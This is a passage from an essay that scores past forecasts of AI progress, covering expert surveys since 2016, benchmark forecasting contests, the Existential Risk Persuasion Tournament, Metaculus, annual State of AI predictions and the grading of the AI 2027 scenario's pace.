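The median forecast for 15 of the tasks was exactly ten years, and those dates passed in mid-2026. The ten-year deadline for respondents who gave probabilities passed at the same time, so all 32 tasks now have a forecast that can be scored. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a new scoring of the full list, but the existing verdicts give a minimum.

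Six of the 15 tasks with ten-year dates had been achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore. Counting the Atari games, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes seven. If each task had a 50% chance of being achieved by now, we would expect seven or eight successes. One more success among the remaining eight tasks would bring the total to eight. These include reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor does, imitating a new Taylor Swift song and beating the fastest runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. At least one success seems likely because AI speech and music have improved so much since 2023.

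The distant forecasts have been less accurate. The researchers' median forecast for the Putnam competition was 2051, 35 years away. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek ran this test itself, on a past paper and with a great deal of computing power. If the result counts, the 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late.

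The most distant date, 50 years, was for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, mentions the announcement in September 2026 of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of more obscure theorems. Its author had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top journal that year. She first decided this prediction had failed, then concluded that the outcome was more ambiguous.

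The 2016 wording requires more than either case shows. A system must prove such theorems routinely and without help, and it must also come up with the theorems itself. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem long ago, so solving it doesn't meet that last condition. Even so, if AI takes another ten years to meet all the conditions, the 2066 date will have been 30 years too late.

Near forecasts have therefore tended to be too early and distant ones too late. By early 2023, AI had not done half of the tasks that the researchers expected within 5.5 years. Those forecasts were too early unless a laboratory could have done the tasks and chose not to. Most of the ten-year tasks completed so far were done four or five years ahead of their forecast dates, and the Putnam result came decades ahead. In effect, the researchers exaggerated the differences in difficulty between tasks.

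Selection explains part of this pattern, because a 35-year forecast can't be shown to be too early after only ten years. The median probabilities of success within ten years are a fairer test. For the four most distant tasks, they were 20%, 5%, 5% and 1%. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 29%, so the Putnam result alone is not very surprising. The chance of at least two would be about 2%. But the Putnam competition and the theorems both depend on progress in mathematics, so success at one makes success at the other more likely.

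The ten-year mark also allows a comparison between the two ways of asking. Across all 32 tasks, the probabilities add up to about 13 successes by mid-2026, while the dates imply about 18. Levermore's 10 tasks, the school essay, the Atari games and the Putnam competition make 13. This count includes every task that any of several graders judged a success, but it leaves out anything else that has happened since 2023, such as improvements in translation. The true number could easily be closer to 18. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts, and carefully grading the 32 tasks could now help answer that.

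### The repeats of 2019 and 2022

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about 18 of the original tasks. They replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which is easier to check but harder for AI to satisfy. Although this change should have pushed the predicted dates later, 13 of the 18 moved earlier, including those for proving theorems (by 11.9 years), writing a bestselling novel (24.7 years) and the Putnam competition (29.3 years).

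Some forecasts in the 2019 survey were more accurate than those from 2016. The 2019 group gave AI an even chance of reaching the milestone for the full set of Atari games by 2024, nine years earlier than the 2016 group's date when answers were combined the same way. AI reached the milestone five or six months after the 2019 group replied, so that group's date was about four years too late, while the 2016 group's was more than 13 years too late.

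Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the original wording. About 740 researchers replied, of whom 45 had also answered in 2016. Alexander graded their median dates the following year and found a very different record. AI had done nine tasks earlier than forecast, and none on time or late. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

Some of the nine had already happened when the 2022 survey went out. Pluribus had won at poker in 2019, but the respondents expected AI to do so in 2027. By Alexander's dating, AI had also grouped unfamiliar images and written simple Python programs in 2021, but the respondents expected both in 2025. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do, so the task must be harder than it sounded.

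That excuse doesn't apply to the milestones ChatGPT met. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey ended, and Alexander reports that the judges credited it with five new milestones. The respondents had expected these to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

The count of nine milestones reached early and none late makes the 2022 group look worse than the evidence warrants. Their earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023.

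The eight results outside the 90% range are stronger evidence. If each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance of happening so soon, about three should have done so. Eight is well above that, but five of the nine early arrivals came from a single system, so they are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones. The exact count is also uncertain, because Alexander lists two more tasks, transcribing speech and making a video from a new angle, as done when grading the 2016 survey but not when grading the 2022 one.

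### How the dates moved

Alexander also compared the dates that the 2016 and 2022 groups gave for each task. The median date moved later by three years over the six years between the surveys. This is a date shift of 0.5, where 0 means the predicted year stayed the same and 1 means it stayed the same number of years away.

That overall figure conceals large differences between near and distant tasks.

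| Distance of the median date in 2016 | Tasks | Median change by 2022 | Date shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8.5 years | 13 | 5 years later | 0.8 |
| 10 years | 15 | 1 year later | 0.2 |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 19 years earlier | −3.2 |
| All | 32 | 3 years later | 0.5 |

The near dates moved later almost as fast as time passed, while the distant dates moved much earlier. The forecast for the Putnam competition went from 2051 to 2027, and the one for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Some of this movement would happen by chance, since the tasks with the most extreme answers in one small sample usually get less extreme answers in the next. But a change of 24 years is hard to explain by chance alone, especially as the 2019 survey had already found a similar change.

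In 2022, the respondents' median date was exactly five years away for 16 of the 32 tasks and exactly ten years away for six. In 2016, it had been five years away for four tasks and ten years away for 15. Respondents seem to have chosen a round number of years based on how hard each task sounded.

### Platt's law

Platt's law is the tendency to predict that advanced AI is the same number of years away, whenever the prediction is made. It is named after Charles Platt, who observed that the number tends to be about 30. Alexander suggests that such a date is close enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that nobody will ask which current research will lead to advanced AI. Someone with no real idea of the date can use it to convey that AI is difficult but possible.

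He suspects that the survey respondents did something similar at shorter distances. Suppose "six years" is the natural way to say that a problem is hard but people are making progress. Researchers asked in 2016 will then say 2022, and researchers asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the event happens in 2023, the forecast made in 2016 is one year too early and the one made in 2022 is five years too late. The older forecast is closer even though both groups reasoned the same way and the later group had six more years of evidence.

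Something similar happened with the tasks that language models learned to do. Models first managed many of these in 2021 and 2022, five or six years after the first survey, so respondents who habitually answered "five years" or "ten years" in 2016 were fairly accurate. The same answers were wrong in 2022 because models could already do the tasks.

A constant yearly chance of success would justify forecasts that always stay the same number of years away, but not a forecast of 2027 for a poker victory that took place in 2019. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. The group expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it had still not done so when Alexander wrote.

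Platt's law doesn't fit the distant tasks, however. The 2022 group's date for the Putnam competition was about two years too late, compared with about 25 years for the 2016 group. The newer forecasts were much more accurate for tasks that had seemed decades away. The older forecasts were more accurate only for tasks that both groups expected within about ten years and that happened to be achieved soon after the second survey.

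### The milestones in the 2023 survey

According to AI Impacts, the next round took place in October 2023, only 14 months after the last, with mostly the same questions. It covered 2,778 researchers from six leading venues, up from about 700 from two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers gave AI at least an even chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, creating a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and, without help, downloading and fine-tuning a large language model (training it further for a particular purpose).

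The target dates for these forecasts haven't passed as of October 2026, so the forecasts can't be proven wrong yet, though milestones reached early can already confirm them. AI programming agents can now write whole websites and run training jobs, so they have probably reached the payment site and language model milestones early. A grader would still have to check how much human help they needed. The song milestone is harder to judge, because someone would have to play AI songs and the musician's own new songs to listeners who know the musician well.

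Even if all three have happened, it would be too soon to say that the 2023 respondents were too cautious. A forecast of "at least an even chance by 2028" is consistent with a high probability of success by 2026, and nobody can score the pending milestones until 2028.

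## Forecasting tournaments and panels since 2021

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the problems of public statements and surveys. The organisers fix the questions, the target dates and the rules for judging outcomes before anyone answers, and they keep every forecast, so nobody has to guess what a forecaster meant. In many of the AI questions, forecasters predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score is much easier to check than a claim that AI can write a good school essay.

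### Steinhardt's contest on benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from school to postgraduate level.

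For June 2022, the forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. Both scores fell outside the range the forecasters considered 90% likely. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. The actual score was 2.3 percentage points above the forecast for video recognition and 3.8 points below it for a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

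The timing of one result made the MATH forecast look especially bad. Nearly all the progress came from a single system, Minerva, whose developers published its score on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the target date had been a day earlier.

Forecasts made in 2022 for June 2023 were more accurate than those made a year earlier. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compared predictions from July and August 2022 with the June 2023 scores. MATH had reached 69.6%, slightly less than he expected, and MMLU had risen slightly more than he expected. Both results were well within his range, and he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed MMLU badly for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022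 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated at the time that combining the advances in two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Even for benchmarks, the outcome of a forecast can depend on the rules. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, but that score would not have counted in Steinhardt's contest, which excluded calculators.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

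The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions. Participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, tried to persuade one another, and could then revise their forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

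By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned how well AI would do on tests: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading-comprehension benchmark), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

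| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, an unbiased forecaster's should average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, an unbiased forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about 0.1% of the time. But the questions were not independent, because better language models helped on all of them. The evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI is therefore strong, though weaker than 0.1% suggests, and the evidence that the experts did is moderate.

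The superforecasters in this tournament initially gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they missed the news, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had seen it. By the final round, one participant cited the failed 12.7% forecast as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts' median for 2024 had reached 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own forecast.

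Steinhardt thought the experts' ranges were still too narrow. They gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 95%, while he gave the same chance to a score above 97.5%. He attributed the difference to having practised calibration more than they had.

### Why experts and superforecasters tied

The experts assigned the AI results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

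Forecasts of climate technology help explain the tie. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

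The superforecasters' figure for carbon capture was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. That made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so a tournament with a different mix of questions could have had a different winner.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH, where the best score rose from 7% to 70% in two years.

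The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. On this record, a group's median is a better choice for short-range forecasts than any one member's opinion, and it is worth comparing with the trend.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers noted in the online discussion of the tournament that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tie is therefore weak evidence of how a random sample of AI researchers would have done.

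### Does short-range accuracy carry over to long-range questions?

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-range results would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI.

The scores did not settle the disagreement. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of risks over the rest of the century were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

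The test had little chance of finding a link, so this result does not show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasts. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI had given similar answers on 45 short-range indicators. If two people agree about 2024 and disagree about 2100, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. Most of the resolved questions were also about subjects other than AI, so a participant's overall score may not reflect their understanding of AI.

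The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions up to about two years ahead, so even the 2024 questions were at or beyond the limit of their proven range. To assess participants without waiting for outcomes, the organisers also asked them to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. But people can predict others' forecasts well without knowing whether those forecasts are right, and the organisers were still testing whether this skill is associated with accurate long-range forecasting.

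A better test will come when the next set of questions resolves in 2030, showing whether the people who were most accurate when forecasting about two years ahead are also the most accurate at about eight. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### LEAP's first results

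The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has regularly surveyed AI specialists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *LEAP's Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the panel's target dates are still in the future, but one early result was far from the forecast.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked what the best AI score would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher. The 2026 forecast was too low by at least 19 percentage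 points, and AI reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two. At the time of the survey, the top four models had solved one each. GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so by the reader's count GPT-5.2 had added only two to the total that AI could solve. One lucky solution changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

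The question also counts the best score on any version of the benchmark, which gets new problems over time. Each new model or set of problems can therefore raise the record, while a weak score on a later version can't lower it. Forecasters who pictured a typical model on a typical set of problems would have predicted too low a score.

Another LEAP forecast may resolve long before its target date. In August and September 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). These are a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem.

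If mathematicians accept the AI-generated solution from September 2026, the forecast of 60% by 2040 will earn a Brier score of 0.16, which is quite good. That score would not reflect how early the event came. The forecast equals about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, so success within about a year would have been very surprising. Counting the forecast before 2040 would also introduce the bias towards early "yes" answers that Lehmann found.

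LEAP has also asked when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares their predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up. Scoring the earlier forecasts requires care, because Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's summary of them gave a very different impression from its full report. Good Judgment works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.

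In April and May 2026, the panel forecast near-term progress on a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a score for these forecasts. They may be hard to score, because METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasts for the 80% success rate should remain usable for longer, because AI reaches that rate only on shorter tasks.

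Panelists have meanwhile raised their expectations of AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose about twice as much.

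### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus has a longer record and a wider range of AI questions, including some on laws, company finances and computer hardware. In May 2023 it reviewed the 152 AI questions that had resolved by then, of which 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a number or a date. This appears to be the latest full review. Metaculus scored the community's median forecast and its own version, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records.

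| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | Continuous ranked probability score, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

On the yes-or-no questions, the community's error was only 17% lower than the error from always answering 50%. On questions about numbers and dates, its error was 44% lower than the error from spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. An earlier analysis of a smaller set of questions described the yes-or-no forecasts as close to chance, based on a Brier score of 0.237.

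A well-calibrated forecaster may expect a Brier score no better than about 0.2 on hard questions. Metaculus calculated that its community, even with perfect calibration, would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. An earlier check, *An Examination of Metaculus' Resolved AI Predictions*, found a score of 0.2027, compared with an expected 0.2032 under perfect calibration. The forecasters seem to have judged their own uncertainty well, though they couldn't often tell how a question would resolve.

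Metaculus forecasters did better on other subjects than on AI. Alexander reports a comparison of 56 AI questions with all 1,373 yes-or-no questions, using Laplace's rule as the baseline. Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 on AI questions and by 1.25 overall, so its advantage on AI was about 70% of its overall advantage. Alexander notes that Metaculus may choose harder questions about AI, or that its users may know less about AI than about other subjects.

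A tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 showed a larger gap. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about numbers and dates. On this version of the log score, higher is better, and 0 is the score for spreading the probability evenly.

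Some of that gap may be due to how long before resolution the forecasts were made. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, replied that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Prieto had compared scores as of the closing day. Forecasters on other questions could often update until the answer was almost known, so the comparison favoured those questions.

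Mühlbacher also objected to the measure Prieto used to judge whether the forecasts beat chance. About 70% of them did better than an even spread of probability, but even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice would do so only two-thirds of the time, because the rarer totals would still come up. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were poor.

### Did the error grow with distance?

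Steinhardt's contest allows the simplest comparison across target dates because the same people forecast the same benchmark for successive years. In 2021 they predicted MATH scores of 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The 2022 forecast was 38 percentage points too low and the 2023 forecast was 49 points too low, so the error grew as the target date got further away. The error could not have kept growing through 2025, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the 2025 forecast could therefore be at most 48 points too low.

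The newer forecasts of MATH scores show that accuracy did not depend only on how far ahead the target date was. Forecasts made in 2021 for 2022 were far off, while those made in 2022 for 2023 were accurate, although both were made about a year ahead. Minerva's sudden jump in score came during the first of those years, and the later forecasters already knew about it.

Prieto found no sign that forecasts in the Open Philanthropy tournament were less accurate when they looked further ahead. Questions that resolved within a year of closing had about the same scores as those that took around two years, even after he allowed for differences in subject. But 42 questions were still unresolved, some with target dates more than six years away, so his result applies only to short-range forecasts.

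Brier scores for Metaculus's yes-or-no questions about AI give a mixed answer.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community median | Metaculus's weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

The community's forecasts got worse with distance, and a year ahead they were no better than saying 50% every time. The weighted forecast was most accurate a year ahead, probably because the questions differed from row to row. Only 13 questions had been open for a year. Questions that stay open longer also tend to resolve "no" more often, which makes them easier for anyone who expects little to happen. Across all subjects, the community's average score a year before resolution was 0.145, much better than its 0.254 on AI.

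The 2022 persuasion tournament can't yet show how accuracy changes with the time between a forecast and its target date, because all its resolved forecasts looked roughly the same distance ahead. The evidence so far covers forecasts up to about two years ahead. Within that range, the kind of question and the timing of sudden advances seem to affect accuracy at least as much as how far ahead the forecast looks.

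### Benchmarks chosen because they look hard

The repeated misses on MATH, MMLU and LiveCodeBench Pro may reflect how people choose questions rather than a general tendency to underestimate AI progress. Researchers usually create a benchmark because existing models do badly on it, and tournament organisers prefer benchmarks with plenty of room for improvement. A low first score can mean that few people have tried the task rather than that it is hard, and scores may then rise quickly once laboratories start working on it. In the discussion of Steinhardt's first results, a reader gave the example of LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Forecasters could have used such cases in 2021 to widen their ranges for MATH.

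Prieto's results support this explanation. Forecasters in his tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Across all questions, he found no bias in either direction. If forecasters simply expected too little of AI, they should have underestimated the other measures too. However, he doubts that all of those measures are informative about AI. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

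Question selection can't easily explain every miss. The best MMLU score was already 67.5% by June 2022, well above the very low scores typical of an untried test, yet participants in the persuasion tournament still underestimated progress on it. The Mathematical Olympiad wasn't designed to defeat computers, although the tournament's organisers may have chosen it because a gold medal seemed remote. More recent forecasts also haven't all been far off in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for a set of one-year benchmark questions were fairly close.

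A fairer test would draw its questions at random from a list of new and established benchmarks, before anyone knew which ones looked interesting. If forecasters still underestimated the scores, the error would come from their view of AI progress. If they underestimated scores only on new benchmarks, they could correct for this by expecting faster early gains on those benchmarks, without changing their predicted dates for other AI milestones.

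## Forecasts one or two years ahead

People who publish their own short-range AI forecasts choose what to predict, whereas tournament forecasters answer questions set by the organisers. These independent forecasters tend to pick events that would surprise their readers. Their forecasts come due within a year or two, so plenty of results can already be checked, but the choice of events affects all of them.

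### Twelve-month predictions since 2018

Since 2018, each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended with a short list of predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition grades each prediction, as originally worded, as a hit, a partial or a miss. Because the predictions always look one year ahead, any change in accuracy must come from something other than the length of the forecast, such as the pace of AI, the difficulty of the chosen events or the grading.

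| Forecast date | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
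| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Accuracy has hardly changed. With half credit for partly correct predictions, the first four lists scored 58% and the last four 56%. The 2025 list had three misses, the same number as each of the three lists before it. It looks far worse than the others if only full hits count, because five of its predictions were graded as partly correct.

One of those five forecasts was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition did become a campaign issue, but the grading came out before the November elections, as State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains, so the forecast was still open. One of the two hits depends on a generous reading. The forecast was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard, and the State of AI Report's scorecard counts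 the Chinese model Kimi K3's first place on a single web-development board. If all 13 partials since 2018 counted as hits, the overall hit rate would be 67% instead of 48%.

None of these percentages measures calibration, because the predictions don't include probabilities. With 33 hits, the forecasters' Brier score would be 0.52, which is terrible, if they were certain of every prediction. If they gave each one a 50% chance, the score would be 0.25 and their calibration would be nearly perfect.

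The hit rate doesn't measure skill either, since most of the predicted events were unlikely. If ten events each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, someone who knows nothing about AI can expect to be right about nine of them by predicting that none will happen. A forecaster who predicts that all ten will happen and is right about five has shown real foresight, despite a hit rate of only 50%. Measuring the foresight in the State of AI predictions would require an estimate of how likely each event looked at the time, and nobody seems to have recorded one.

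Many of the incorrect predictions expected events too soon. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened by 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true after its deadline. A few predictions got the direction of change wrong, such as one that investment in humanoid robots would fade.

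Predictions about what AI companies would do were the most accurate (75% with half credit, in lists up to 2024), and those about investment and geopolitics were the least accurate (38% each). Each of these last two categories had only four predictions, so changing one miss to a hit would raise that category's figure from 38% to 63%.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

A scenario can show whether a forecaster's whole picture of the future is too fast or too slow, which a list of separate events can't. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. It includes figures for benchmark scores, computing power, company revenue and much else.

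Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario has the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, a pace of roughly one third.

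Of the 15 such predictions, seven concerned computing power. The mean pace across all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. This gave 58% to 66%, with a headline figure of 65%. The choice is sensible because the amount of computing power is by itself a poor guide to what AI can do with it, but averaging this way lowers the measured pace by as much as a quarter.

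If progress is steadily slower than forecast, events predicted further ahead arrive later by a larger margin. At 65% of the forecast pace, an event predicted one year ahead takes 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 years, so it arrives 0.54 years late. An event predicted three years ahead takes 4.62 years and arrives 1.62 years late.

| Pace | Delay for a target one year ahead | Delay for a target three years ahead |
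|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6.5 months | 1.6 years |
| 75% | 4 months | 1 year |
| 90% | 1.3 months | 4 months |

The group applied the same calculation to its own scenario, in which the leap from automated programming to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 32 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The delay at that pace grows with the length of the forecast, so if a one-year forecast came out half a year late, adding half a year to every later date would still make those dates too early.

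But the results for 2025 were far from uniform, whereas a single pace assumes that everything slips in proportion. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. In the scenario, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual rise, to 74.5%, was less than a fifth of that.

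Even that last result varies by source. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, reports 80% for the same model in August and 82% for a newer one at the end of September, and calls the forecast remarkably close. The sources probably differ because companies publish one score for a single attempt and a higher one for a method that uses extra computation.

The group's estimate of how much AI speeds up research was also well behind schedule, partly because the starting point had changed. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. A forecast that starts from the wrong level can miss later levels even if it predicts growth correctly. In a reply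 to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that the changed starting point arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

Three members of the group, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, repeated the exercise in August 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast.

The set of predictions had changed, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that AI sped up by that much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also splits the estimate of AI's help with research into one figure for public models and another for companies' internal models. The largest numerical error was in the prediction about public attention to AI, which did not rise at all in the survey chosen to measure it. The story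 predicted for mid-2026 was also partly wrong. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, though the predicted gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was close to an estimate of four months.

Less than three months later, progress had moved ahead of the scenario on one important measure. METR had studied Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from the inside and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario had predicted that level for 24 months after its publication, but it was reached after 19, which is about 126% of the predicted pace.

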